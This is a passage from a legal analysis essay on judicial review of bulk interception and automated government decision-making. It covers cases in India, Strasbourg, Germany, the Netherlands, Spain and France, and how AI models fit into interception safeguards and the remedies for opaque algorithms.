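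A group of parents asked the court to strike the scheme down. According to SFLC.in, their objections included the lack of legislation and the long-term tracking of children. Their lawyer, Indira Jaising, argued that the scheme failed on legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality. If it was compulsory in practice, she had a strong case on legality alone.

The three judges, led by Chief Justice Surya Kant, disposed of the petition at that hearing, before the government had replied and without going through the stages of the proportionality test. They adopted and extended to the whole country an Orissa High Court ruling that had told the authorities to consider adding an option to refuse to the consent form. The form in that case had allowed schools to share pupils' data with others, including recruitment agencies, according to SCC Online. Deccan Chronicle's *SC to Direct CBSE to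 Add Opt-Out Option in APAAR Consent Form* reports the High Court's view that a right to withdraw later cannot replace a right to refuse at the start. The government had already accepted that ruling, as Hindustan Times' *SC to direct CBSE to adopt Orissa HC’s opt-out safeguard* (2026) notes, so the order probably placed little new burden on it.

Consent is a sensible answer to part of the problem, because a scheme that parents can really refuse needs much less justification. But the order does not quash the board's circulars or specify what happens to a pupil who cannot register for her exams because her parents refused.

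The judges called the parents' fears of data misuse "misconceived" because the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 would govern everything the authorities did with the data. Most of the Act's duties do not take effect until May 2027, so unless the order makes them binding sooner, the judges were relying on protections that were not yet in force.

Neither of the court's two solutions would help the schoolteacher in Pune. An agency that searches people's records in secret cannot ask for their consent, and a notice under section 17(2)(a) would exempt it from the Act.

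## Testing safeguards for bulk interception

The Aadhaar judges could ask whether a woman at a ration shop needed to give her fingerprints, because they knew who she was and what the state wanted from her. Judges cannot ask whether an agency tapping an undersea cable needs a particular person's messages, because the agency does not know in advance whose messages it will collect. The European Court of Human Rights faced this problem in two judgments of 25 May 2021, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. Its seventeen-judge Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, accepted bulk interception in principle, examined the controls on the agencies, and found that both countries had violated the right to privacy.

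### From the cable to the analyst

Suppose the schoolteacher in Pune emails a cousin in Dubai, and an intelligence agency taps the cable that carries the message.

1. Collect: the agency copies everything that passes along the cable.
2. Filter: computers throw away traffic that is unlikely to matter, such as films.
3. Search: computers compare the rest with selectors, which are search terms. A strong selector, such as an email address, points to one person. A complex query combines several features, for example messages from a certain town that use a certain encryption program.
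4. Examine: an analyst reads what the search has picked out.
5. Keep: the agency stores the selected messages and may write a report on them.
6. Share: it passes messages or reports to other agencies, sometimes abroad.

GCHQ told the court that when it checked a message only against strong selectors and found no match, it discarded the message immediately. It said it kept messages that also went through complex queries for a few days, and those it selected for examination usually for a few months at most. It also said it kept records of who had contacted whom for up to several months, even when nothing matched, because analysts wanted to piece together threats that nobody had yet noticed.

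The judges held that the intrusion begins at collection and grows with each stage. They thought it slight when an agency collects messages and immediately discards them, and most serious when someone analyses information about a particular person. Three judges, Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak, agreed with the result but thought collection was already a significant intrusion. It puts the messages of millions of people in the state's hands, and people who suspect this may change what they write.

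For an ordinary phone tap, the Strasbourg court requires the law to specify which offences justify it and which categories of people it may target. A judge can ask why the police suspect the target and whether they could follow him instead. These tests don't work for bulk interception of a cable, because the agency is looking for threats it does not yet know about. A judge can still ask whether the agency needs to intercept a particular cable, but the answer depends on what the traffic contains, which nobody knows until the agency has collected it.

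So the court gave governments wide discretion to decide whether to run bulk interception at all, and much less in how they run it.

### The eight matters

In secret surveillance cases, the court tests legality and necessity together by asking whether the law contains adequate safeguards. In the 2021 judgments, it listed eight matters that the law must clearly define.

| What the law must define | Britain | Sweden |
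|---|---|---|
| 1. Grounds for ordering interception | Broad, but acceptable if other controls were strong | Met |
| 2. When the agency may intercept a person's messages | Met | Met |
| 3. How approval works | Failed: a minister gave it, without being told the categories of selectors | Met: a special court gives it |
| 4. How staff select, examine and use material | Failed in part: nobody had to approve selectors tied to a person in advance, and the limits on what analysts could read were vague | Met, though only internal instructions required staff to keep logs |
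| 5. Precautions when sharing | Met | Failed: no duty to consider privacy before sending material abroad |
| 6. Duration, storage and deletion | Met, though the actual storage periods should have been published | Mostly met: no general rule on deleting material without personal data |
| 7. Independent supervision | Met | Met |
| 8. Independent review afterwards | Met | Failed: the supervisor reviewed complaints about its own work and gave no reasons |

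The judges then assessed each system as a whole, so that a strong safeguard could make up for a weak one. They also required "end-to-end safeguards". The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage. A body independent of the government, though not necessarily a court, must approve the operation at the start, and independent bodies must supervise it and be able to review it afterwards.

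Britain's controls were weakest at the warrant stage. When GCHQ applied for a warrant, it told the minister why it wanted the material and what sorts of cables it would tap, but not what kinds of selectors it would use. Analysts who later added a selector had to choose a reason from a drop-down menu and type an explanation. An independent commissioner, usually a retired senior judge, audited these records and in 2016 was impressed by their quality. But the court wanted someone other than the analyst to check the justification before any search using a selector that identified a person. The minister also signed a certificate limiting what analysts could read, with descriptions as general as "material providing intelligence on terrorism".

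Sweden's signals intelligence agency, the FRA, needs a permit from the Foreign Intelligence Court, where a lawyer or judge represents the public's interest in privacy and can read the whole file. But the FRA could send intelligence abroad whenever it thought this served the national interest, without considering the harm to anyone named in it. The government replied that foreign partners had their own interest in keeping the intelligence secret, but that interest does little to protect the people named in the material.

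Anyone could ask the Swedish inspectorate to check whether the FRA had intercepted their messages unlawfully. The inspectorate carried out 141 such checks between 2009 and 2018 and found nothing improper. That may be correct, but the inspectorate also supervised the FRA and gave it access to the cables, so it was partly checking its own work. It told people only that it had investigated. The court compared this unfavourably with Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which publishes legal rulings.

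The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against Britain's interception system and by fifteen votes to two against Sweden's. The judges voted twelve to five in Britain's favour on its rules for requesting intelligence from foreign agencies, according to the court's press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021).

Two of the court's other rulings are important for AI. It refused to assume that records of who contacted whom are less sensitive than the messages themselves, because software can build an intimate picture of someone from them. GCHQ had admitted making possibly many thousands of searches of such records each week about people in Britain. The court also held that a judge or similar independent body must first approve any selector that is linked to a journalist or highly likely to bring up journalists' confidential material. A colleague inside the agency can approve any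 other selector.

### The dispute over procedural review

Marko Milanovic, a scholar of international law, called the British judgment a "permanent normalisation of mass surveillance in human rights terms". The ECHR Blog's *Guest Post on Big Brother Watch and Others v UK* (2021) quotes him and calls the applicants' victory Pyrrhic because the court did not treat bulk surveillance as a harm in itself. Mark Klamberg, in Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother’s Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021), also finds "normalization" the more accurate description. Monika Zalnieriute calls the court's method "procedural fetishism" in Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Fetishism and Mass Surveillance under the ECHR* (2021). *Much Ado About Mass Surveillance* (Watt, 2021) is less harsh, noting that the court condoned mass surveillance but also set new safeguards for every member state.

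The critics have a strong point about scale. If one country taps ten cables and its neighbour taps a thousand, under identical laws and supervisors, the eight matters do not distinguish between them, because none sets a maximum. The court leaves the national authorities to decide whether the thousand cables are necessary.

It also spent very little time on whether bulk interception itself is necessary. In the British case, it relied on David Anderson's finding that no alternative would be sufficient. In the Swedish case, it repeated that conclusion almost word for word without citing any Swedish evidence.

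Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque voted against both governments but rejected most of the majority's reasoning and accused the majority of arguing in a circle. Governments said they could not show suspicion against individuals because bulk interception was untargeted, and it was untargeted because nobody required suspicion. He summed up the British government's case as "trust us" and complained that the judges had not even insisted on learning how many selectors GCHQ used. By his count, 23 European states explicitly or implicitly prohibited untargeted bulk interception, while the European Court of Human Rights listed seven that officially ran bulk systems.

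An intelligence agency should need grounds for suspicion before it searches intercepted communications using a strong selector, such as a person's email address. The agency has already identified that person, so it could explain why it suspects them, just as the police would before tapping their phone. Without this requirement, an agency that lacks grounds for a phone tap can get many of the same messages through bulk interception. Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak wanted a judge to approve such searches, since an analyst's colleague can hardly be a disinterested check. The argument for requiring suspicion is weaker for complex queries, where the agency is looking for someone it cannot name.

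The three judges also feared that assessing each system as a whole would weaken every safeguard, because a government could fail on one and make up for it with another. The court, however, praised Britain's commissioner and tribunal but held that they could not compensate for the missing controls at the start.

Centrum för rättvisa, the Swedish group that won its case, does not oppose bulk interception. Its *European Court of Human Rights Sweden’s mass surveillance violates right to privacy* quotes the group's head, Fredrik Bergman, as saying that surveillance plays "a vital role in keeping us safe" but needs robust safeguards. The best argument for this position is that a supervisor with access to the building can read the search logs every year, while a court in Strasbourg sees a system once in a decade and mostly from the outside. In 2016, British inspectors examined 970 interception warrants,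 equal to 61% of the number in force at the end of the year.

It is harder to tell how far approval restrains an agency. *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report*, from IPCO, the office of Britain's current supervisor, lists just under 360,000 authorisations across all investigatory powers in 2023, and 386 inspections. The office's judges refused few applications for the more intrusive powers, which IPCO attributes to careful preparation by the agencies and rigorous scrutiny by the judges. But the refusal rate would also be low if the judges approved applications without scrutiny. A better measure would be how often they sent an application back or narrowed it before approving it.

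Supervisors can also lose their independence quickly. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the American oversight board, leaving it without a quorum. An earlier report by the board had discredited the bulk collection of phone records.

### Harder limits in Germany and in later Strasbourg cases

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already ruled on the same kind of surveillance on 19 May 2020. Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists had challenged the law that let the BND, the foreign intelligence service, monitor foreigners' communications abroad. The court held that the constitution's protection of private communications and press freedom binds the BND wherever it operates and whoever it listens to. It accepted that the service could search traffic without prior suspicion but struck the law down, allowing it to stay in force until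 the end of 2021.

The German judges required limits that are not among the eight matters. The legislature must limit the volume of data the service can take from each route and the geographical area it covers. It must also provide special protection for journalists and lawyers, and supervision by a body that works like a court. The judges added that the law may need to regulate algorithms so that independent supervisors can, in principle, follow how they work.

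A cap needs careful drafting. An older German statute on messages between Germany and other countries limits interception to 20% of a route's capacity, so if a cable runs at a quarter of its capacity, the agency could copy four fifths of the traffic and stay within the limit. In October 2024 the court found part of that statute unconstitutional too, partly because its supervision was not court-like enough.

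The European Court of Human Rights has found further violations since 2021, in cases that did not concern cable tapping. In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), there was a violation even though Bulgarian law already required a judge to approve secret surveillance. The court found that in practice judges often approved applications without giving proper reasons.

In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), brought by four activists and a lawyer, the court found three violations. One was in an anti-terrorism law that let the head of the security agency put a foreigner under surveillance for three months without independent approval. Britain's system had the same kind of flaw, because a minister approved interception.

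*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) is the best counterexample to the criticism that the court only checks procedure. Russian law required messaging services to store everyone's messages for six months and help the security service decrypt them. In 2017 the security service ordered Telegram, a messaging app, to help it read the encrypted chats of six terrorism suspects. Telegram refused, saying it could not do so without weakening encryption for all its users. The judges accepted that reasoning and held the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages disproportionate. Safeguards on the use of the messages would not have solved the problem, because weaker encryption would have affected people whom no one was investigating.

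An applicant could use the same argument against AI when it harms everyone, regardless of who is later searched. The argument would be harder to apply to a model that reads stored messages, because reading them does not by itself make anyone's phone less secure.

### Where AI fits in the stages

The four stages in the 2021 judgments assume that a machine searches and a person reads. A language model does something between searching and reading. The agency could tell it, in plain English, to read every message on the cable and flag anyone who might be helping to smuggle weapons. The model would do this without matching an address or a keyword, and it could summarize the schoolteacher's emails before any analyst had seen her name.

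The court put the need for safeguards at its highest where information about a particular person "will be analysed" or where an analyst examines the content of messages. Only the second case requires a human reader. A model that produces a summary or a suspicion score for an identifiable person has analysed information about that person. This gives a claimant a good reply if the government argues, as it probably would, that this is still the search stage, where the intrusion is moderate, because no human has read anything.

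The change in scale is another reason to treat the model's work as examination. Suppose a cable carries 100 million messages a day and the selectors pick out 10,000, which 50 analysts read, 200 each. If a model reads all 100 million, the analysts' working hours no longer limit the search. The same change led the German judges to require a separate justification for Hesse's police software.

The approval stage would also have to change. The court requires an application to identify at least the categories of selectors, so that the approving body can judge whether they are proportionate. "Anyone who might be helping to smuggle weapons" is loosely a category, but which people it catches depends on the model. The approving body would need to know which model will read the messages, what exact instruction it will follow and how it performed in tests, and the agency should have to seek approval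 again if it changes the model.

The court already requires detailed records at each stage. A model would make supervision easier in this respect because it can log every message it reads and every flag it raises, which no analyst could do. But supervisors would need software to search a log of 100 million readings.

### Models that outlast the data

One Swedish power comes close to AI training. The FRA can intercept signals to develop its own technology, outside the eight purposes for which it gathers intelligence. Pinto de Albuquerque called this a "legal black hole". The majority, which rated the intrusion as very low, accepted the power because the FRA was interested only in the systems and routes that carried the messages, needed a court permit, and could not use what it learned as intelligence unless one of the eight purposes applied.

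An agency could cite this ruling to justify training a model on intercepted messages, since training does not produce a report about anybody. But the majority's main reason would not apply, because an engineer can study the routes messages take without knowing what they say, while a language model learns from their content. The agency would then use the trained model for intelligence work, a purpose the FRA's test data was never supposed to serve.

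The deletion safeguard is harder to apply to AI models. The British statute required GCHQ to destroy all copies, extracts and summaries of intercepted material once it no longer needed them. If the agency trains a model on intercepted messages and then deletes them, the model may still be in use years later. Its weights can contain copies of the messages, though the weights themselves are not a copy in the ordinary sense. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early language model, to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data word for word.

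A court could deal with this by treating the model as a summary of the material, with its own deletion date. The agency would need to record which data went into which model and periodically retrain without the expired material, which would be expensive but possible. There is a precedent for ordering a model's deletion. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the face recognition software it had developed with users' photographs. If a court thought full deletion went too far, it could order the agency to test whether the model reproduces people's messages and to stop using it if it does.

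### Britain's rules on datasets and its supervisor on AI

Britain's intelligence agencies hold bulk personal datasets, which are collections of data mostly about people of no interest to them. Normally a minister must sign a warrant for these datasets and an independent judge must approve it. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024, passed partly to make AI training easier, created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have "low or no reasonable expectation of privacy". The government's examples included news articles and academic papers.

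Under the lighter procedure, a judge can approve a whole category of datasets for a year. The agency's head, or an official acting for the head, can then authorise each dataset in the category without returning to the judge. To decide whether the expectation of privacy is low, the agency must consider factors such as the nature of the data, whether the people concerned made the data public, and how widely known the data already are.

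The test seems sensible for an archive of newspapers but doubtful for holiday photographs that a teacher has posted publicly. She expects a few hundred people to glance at them, but an agency could use them to train face recognition. Each photograph might count as public, but a million people's photographs together could reveal where they live and who their friends are. The test applies to the dataset, while the intrusion depends mostly on what the agency does with it.

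Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* objects that the use of personal data for machine learning was introduced through a code of practice rather than legislation. The European Court of Human Rights has treated a published code as part of the law, as in *Big Brother Watch*, so this objection alone might not win a case. Privacy International also warns that the Act's separate rules on datasets held by other organisations could let agencies use stolen or hacked data.

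In spring 2025 Britain's supervisor, IPCO, published two documents on AI. It said it is interested in AI that affects people's privacy or widens the scope of surveillance, and a model that reads everything would do both. One document is a framework from its panel of technical advisers to help officials decide whether a particular model is a suitable and justified way to reach their goal. IPCO says the framework does not replace the legal test of proportionality. The framework's main value may be that it gets officials to ask about the model before they apply to use it, which leaves a written record for a judge or inspector.

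In December 2025 the government presented IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* (2025) to Parliament. The ministerial statement, on Parallel Parliament (2025), describes the report as positive about how the powers were used and notes that the system covers more than 600 public authorities. The report also contains a chapter of about eleven pages on errors and breaches.

### India's review by officials

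In *People's Union for Civil Liberties v. Union of India* (1996), India's Supreme Court held that phone tapping violates the right to life and liberty unless the government follows a fair procedure. It declined to require a judge's approval in advance and instead told the government to set up a review committee. The committee still exists under interception rules that the government reissued in December 2024.

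The home secretary approves central government interception orders, and a committee of the cabinet secretary and the secretaries for legal affairs and telecommunications reviews them. The committee must meet at least every two months, and it can set an order aside and have the intercepted messages destroyed. No judge or outsider takes part, and the committee does not hear from the person concerned or anyone representing her.

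In 2018 an expert committee drafting a data-protection law, led by the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna, reported that the reviewing officials had the "unrealistic task" of checking 15,000 to 18,000 orders at each meeting. Even if they spent a full eight hours on nothing else, they would have less than two seconds for each order. The committee urged the government to introduce a law on the oversight of intelligence gathering. Parliament has not passed one, and the 2023 data-protection Act that followed the committee's work instead contains the exemption in section 17(2)(a).

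Newer figures are hard to find. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, asked the Home Ministry in December 2018 how many electronic surveillance orders it had approved. In 2022, with the request still in dispute, the ministry replied that it did not have the information because it destroys such records every six months. Unlike deleting intercepted messages, which protects the people who wrote them, deleting the number of orders protects only the ministry.

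India would fail the Strasbourg list's requirements on approval, supervision and later review, because officials of the same government carry out all three. It would probably do badly on the grounds for interception too. Section 20(2) of the Telecommunications Act 2023 requires a public emergency or a public safety interest, but it lets the government intercept messages to or from any "class of persons" or on any particular subject, which is broad enough to cover interception of a whole cable.

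The Indian courts are not bound by the list, but they could easily adopt it by relying on Justice Kaul's opinion in *Puttaswamy*, which demands procedural guarantees against abuse. The schoolteacher's lawyers should ask for independent approval first, because a judge could order it without knowing any secrets about the agency's software. An independent body that had to approve each new model would also be the first outsider to find out how often the model is wrong.

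## Reviewing automated decisions about individuals

Governments also use software to decide who gets benefits, whose claims to check for fraud and whom to treat as a risk. Unlike the schoolteacher in Pune, who may never learn that software flagged her, a woman who loses her ration card finds out the next time she goes for rice. When someone challenges such a decision, the judge knows who was harmed and what they lost, which is more than a judge usually knows in a surveillance case. But the judge may not know why the decision was made, because the official may only have followed the software's result, and the government or the company that built the software may refuse to explain it.

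### The Dutch fraud model

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) was a Dutch government tool for finding people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes, or breaking labour law. Two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax authority, could ask the social affairs minister to run it. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes the steps in this process.

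1. Each body sent its records to a foundation that handles data for local councils.
2. The foundation replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, linked the records and ran them through a risk model.
3. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones. Anyone above a cut-off score was a potential hit.
4. The foundation decoded the hits, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided which were worth investigating.
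5. The minister issued a "risk report" on each person who remained. The bodies could keep it for up to two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it.

The law listed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts, pensions, education, fines and benefits. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data the list left out. The government announced each project in its official gazette, but nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that they appeared in a risk report.

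Some of the warning signs were sensible. The government mentioned someone who received social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance as a married one, and someone who rented several lock-up garages and registered many vehicles within a short time. But it would not disclose the full list, the points or the cut-off, because people could then adjust their conduct.

Several civil society groups sued, and a trade union federation joined them. Two writers also sued as individuals, but the court declined to hear their claims because they could not show any connection to a SyRI project. Few people could have shown one, given how little the government told them.

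On 5 February 2020 the court held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention. It left open whether the legislation met the legality requirement, but accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing social need, citing undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between half a billion and a billion euros in welfare fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls this part of the judgment "somewhat disappointing". The claimants had argued that the projects achieved nothing, but the judges said the government did not have to prove beforehand that SyRI would work.

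The government lost on the balancing test. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and did not use deep learning, a kind of AI that finds its own patterns in data. The judges said they could not check this because the government had shown them neither the model nor any other verifiable information. They were willing to assume that SyRI did not use deep learning yet, but the legislation allowed it. They also saw no way for people named in a risk report to defend themselves, or for anyone else to know whether the government had processed their own data properly.

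Because of the secrecy, the judges also could not rule out discrimination. The government confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The claimants said this would make poor areas look worse than they were, and a simple example supports their argument. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people on benefits, of whom 50 are cheating. If inspectors check 400 people in the first district and nobody in the second, they will find about 20 cheats in the first and none in the second. A model adjusted on those results would send inspectors back to the first district. The SyRI rules required the participating bodies to report their results so that the ministry could evaluate and adjust the model.

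The court thought that targeting poor districts could be proportionate, but it was concerned that the software might link people on the basis of low income or an immigrant background, and that outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards prevented this. The analysts' review did not reassure the judges, because how the analysts made their final selection was also secret.

No independent reviewer checked a project before it began. Each body assessed only whether its own data were necessary, and nobody had to consider the combined effect. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

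The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, but it refused to order the government to disclose the risk models or destroy the data, so the claimants won without learning what the models contained.

### How much of SyRI depends on data-protection law

The GDPR applied to SyRI, so the case does not directly show what would happen to an exempt agency. The judges used the GDPR's principles of transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation to interpret Article 8 of the Convention, without deciding whether SyRI violated any particular article of the GDPR. The Dutch government did not object to this use of the principles, but a government defending an exempt agency would.

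Without data-protection law, the court's criticism of the government's impact assessment would no longer apply, because only the GDPR required one. The court's criticism that the list of data was too broad would be weaker but could still apply, since the range of data also affects how serious the interference is.

The court's main objection would stand without the GDPR, because Article 8 itself requires safeguards against abuse and arbitrariness. The judges relied on *S. and Marper* (2008), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain for keeping the DNA and fingerprints of people it had not convicted. The European Court said that a state claiming to pioneer a new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. A government cannot justify interfering with private life if no court can examine the system it uses. A lack of independent approval also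 counts against an exempt agency, because the European Court required such approval for bulk interception in 2021.

An intelligence agency would answer that national security gives it more discretion than a benefits office has, and could add that the Hague court did not treat the bulk interception cases as a direct guide to SyRI. Both points are fair, but they bear more on how much the agency may keep secret from the public than on how much it may keep from the judge.

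A Dutch police case shows that claimants can also win on legality. Rotterdam police used an automated system to label people as safety risks and then searched them without immediate suspicion. The Council of Europe's *Table of domestic caselaw based on the responses received on the questionnaire* (2025) reports that in 2021 the Hague Court of Appeal found the aim suitable but the legal authority not specific enough to allow searches based on a past score.

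### Telangana's cancelled ration cards

In 2016, the Indian state of Telangana began using Samagra Vedika, a system that combines records from several government databases into a profile of each resident. According to the Pulitzer Center, officials deciding on welfare applications had to check whether the system approved the applicant. They could follow its result or give reasons and evidence for departing from it, which gave busy officials a strong incentive to follow it.

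Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards without hearing the cardholders. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* puts the figure at 2.1 million and reports that an algorithm using 17 parameters was behind the cancellations. Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, lost her card because the system had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

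S.Q. Masood, the activist who also challenged facial recognition in Hyderabad, brought a case on behalf of everyone affected. The Telangana High Court dismissed it in March 2021 because the pandemic lockdown had ended. Two Supreme Court judges heard his appeal on 27 April 2022. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) quotes them telling the state that this was "not a luxury litigation".

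The Supreme Court of India's *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), barely a page long, ordered the state to check every cancelled ration card in the field, to consider complaints from cardholders without undue delay, and to explain on affidavit what checks it had made before cancelling. India had no comprehensive data-protection law at the time, and the order did not depend on one. The judges responded to the complaint that the state had taken away people's food without first hearing them, and did not discuss privacy, proportionality or how the software worked.

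By July 2022 officials had re-checked about 206,000 cards and found that about 15,500 (7.5%) of the holders were entitled to them. If that rate held for all 1.9 million, the state would have wrongly cancelled more than 140,000 cards. The real number could be lower, because people who complain are more likely than others to have a good case, or higher, because some of the poorest may have moved away or given up. The state could fairly say that most of the re-checked cancellations were right, but a visit beforehand would have caught the wrong ones before anyone went hungry.

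Bee and at least four other women went to the High Court separately. In November 2023 the court found two of the petitioners eligible, but The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that they still had to wait for the state to issue new cards. Two months later the state invited applications for ration cards and used the same technology to process them, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

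No outsider has fully examined the software. Amnesty International (2024) could not finish its audit because it failed to get access. Posidex Technologies, the private company that runs the software, did not answer the journalists' questions.

### What a judge cannot decide without the model

A secret model causes problems at almost every stage of the proportionality test. At the legality stage, a rule that takes ration cards from car owners is clear enough to follow, but one that takes them from people whom software links to a car is much less clear, because its effect depends on how loosely the software matches names.

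At the suitability stage, the judge needs to know how often the software mistakes one person for another. The Hague court let the government pass this stage without such evidence. That is hard to defend, because the government had launched five SyRI projects since 2015 and could have reported their results.

The necessity stage of proportionality review concerns whether less data would be enough. If Telangana could drop ten of its 17 parameters and still find nearly all the ineligible cardholders, those ten would be unnecessary, but only someone who could run the software with and without them would know.

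The balancing stage of proportionality review depends on who bears a system's errors. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used nationality as an indicator in a model for detecting fraudulent claims, which the Dutch data-protection authority found discriminatory. No court would have approved the model knowing that it used nationality, but a judge who saw only the aim of preventing fraud might have. An agency exempt from data-protection law has no such regulator, so a judge may be the first outsider with a chance of finding such a variable.

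### Comparing the remedies

Courts have used four remedies against opaque decisions, and some of them suit an exempt agency much better than others.

| Remedy | For a woman who lost her ration card | For the schoolteacher flagged by an exempt agency |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the model | Outside experts can look for errors | The agency would refuse, but could show it to a judge |
| Re-examination by a person | She gets the card back if an official finds her eligible | An independent reviewer could clear her without telling her |
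| Giving reasons | She can reply that her husband never owned a car | She would probably get none while the system is secret |
| Putting the burden of proof on the state | The state must prove that she is not entitled | The agency must prove to a judge that its software is reliable, or lose |

The main recent ruling on disclosure comes from Spain, where the Supreme Court ordered the government on 11 September 2025 to release the source code of BOSCO, a government program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The transparency group Civio (2025) had first asked for the code in 2018. In the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the judges weighed the government's security and intellectual property arguments against the public's right to information, and found that neither justified keeping the code secret.

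The Spanish case rested on freedom of information law, so a data-protection exemption would not have affected it. An Indian claimant could ask for Telangana's code under the Right to Information Act, which protects trade secrets but lets the public interest override that protection. The Act mostly exempts intelligence agencies, though, so it would not help the schoolteacher.

A programmer can read BOSCO's rules and find a mistake, but can learn little from a trained model's code without its test results and a description of its training data.

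Re-examination by a person can correct an error even if nobody understands the model, as it did in Telangana, but the review has to be real. According to the minutes of an ethics working group at CNAF, the French family benefits agency (CNAF, 2025), a decision may legally count as automated despite a person's involvement if the score is decisive. The Court of Justice took a similar view of passenger records when it made their lawfulness depend on a proper manual check. An official who must write a justification only when she disagrees with the computer has an incentive to agree, so she is not doing such a check. Requiring a justification in both cases would remove that incentive.

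Giving people reasons for a decision helps most against simple errors in the data, and less against a score that combines hundreds of details. In a 2024 case about a civil engineer whom an algorithm had refused a state subsidy, Greece's highest administrative court held that an automated decision must include an explanation of the main stages of the calculation and the facts used. Quintana (2026), the judge who wrote the BOSCO ruling, also treats reasons as a substantive requirement for automated decisions. Reasons would have solved Bee's problem, since she could have answered the claim about the car in one sentence.

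The burden of proof is probably the most useful of the four for reviewing an exempt agency. The SyRI judges let the government keep its model secret but ruled against it. India's Supreme Court could do the same in the schoolteacher's case. The agency would then have to either show the judges how reliable its software is, in a closed hearing if necessary, or stop using it.

Judges can also exclude evidence obtained through unjustified profiling. The Dutch student finance agency profiled students to find those who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. In 2024 a court in Overijssel held that the profiling selected students from particular backgrounds without sufficient justification, and excluded the resulting evidence. Excluding evidence gives an agency a reason to test for bias beforehand, but it helps only people who find out that a model selected them.

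### Would disclosure help fraudsters?

The Dutch government reasonably feared that fraudsters would evade detection if they knew what triggered an investigation. For example, a fraudster who knew that renting three garages would trigger one, but renting two would not, would rent only two. Benefits agencies and the police also have limited staff, who would waste time if the people they were looking for could easily stay below the cut-off.

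The objection is weak when the software only applies the rules for a benefit, as BOSCO does. Those rules are already in the legislation, and someone who changes her circumstances to meet them is entitled to the benefit. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) argues that public bodies' algorithms should be as open as regulations, because both settle decisions in advance.

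The objection is stronger for software that chooses whom to investigate, but even then governments can publish the types of data used and the error rates while withholding the exact points and cut-off. Many warning signs are also hard to fake because they come from records that the person does not control.

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, uses a score to choose which claimants' files to check (CNAF, 2026). On 15 January 2026, after years of refusing to disclose the code it was using, it published the code of its new model. Five days later, it was still defending secrecy before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, according to a court filing by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026). CNAF can hardly argue that disclosure is impossible, though it can argue that an old model is still sensitive if the new one works in a similar way. It is too early to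 tell whether publishing the code will increase fraud. The court does not appear to have ruled on the challenge yet.

Publishing the current model also does not help someone the agency scored with the previous one. The claimants are still asking for the version in use when the agency made the challenged decision. A court should therefore require agencies to keep every version they have used, because the next update could otherwise erase the evidence.

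Random checks are another answer, and the CNAF working group expected that it would be hard to avoid discussing them. Fraudsters cannot avoid random selection by learning how it works. Random checks would catch fewer fraudsters per visit than a good model, but they would show how common fraud is in each district, which inspections concentrated in "problem districts" cannot do. An agency could choose most of its cases with a model and a tenth at random, and give a judge the results of both.

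## What governments did after courts ruled

Governments that lose surveillance cases usually write a better law and continue the surveillance. Police in Hesse used hessenDATA, their Palantir-based platform, in about 14,000 cases a year before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set strict conditions for such software in February 2023. They now use it about 15,000 times a year, according to Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026), in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, a hackers' association's submission to the same court. The average search may have become less intrusive, but the police did not search less often after the ruling.

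A few programmes did end or shrink, though court rulings were rarely the only reason.

| Outcome | Programme | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ended | SyRI, the Dutch fraud model | The government did not appeal |
| Ended | American bulk phone records | Congress replaced the programme weeks after the 2015 ruling, and the narrower version produced little |
| Ended | Kenya's Huduma Namba | A new government dropped it and launched another identity scheme in 2023 |
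| Narrowed | Britain's DNA database | Parliament ordered mass deletion |
| Narrowed | Jamaica's identity register | A 2021 law made enrolment voluntary |
| Same programme, better legal text | Police data analysis in Hesse, French data retention, British bulk interception | The judges accepted the aim and asked for tighter rules |
| No change | Face recognition in the Moscow metro | Russia had left the European Convention |

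### Germany's second round of police laws

The 2023 judgment gave police more freedom to use the software if the statute itself limited the data and methods. Hesse's parliament met its deadline by passing a new section 25a, which lists the situations in which officers may use the software. GFF, the civil liberties group that won the 2023 case, accuses the legislature in *Information and resources on automated data analysis* of leaving essential rules to the police.

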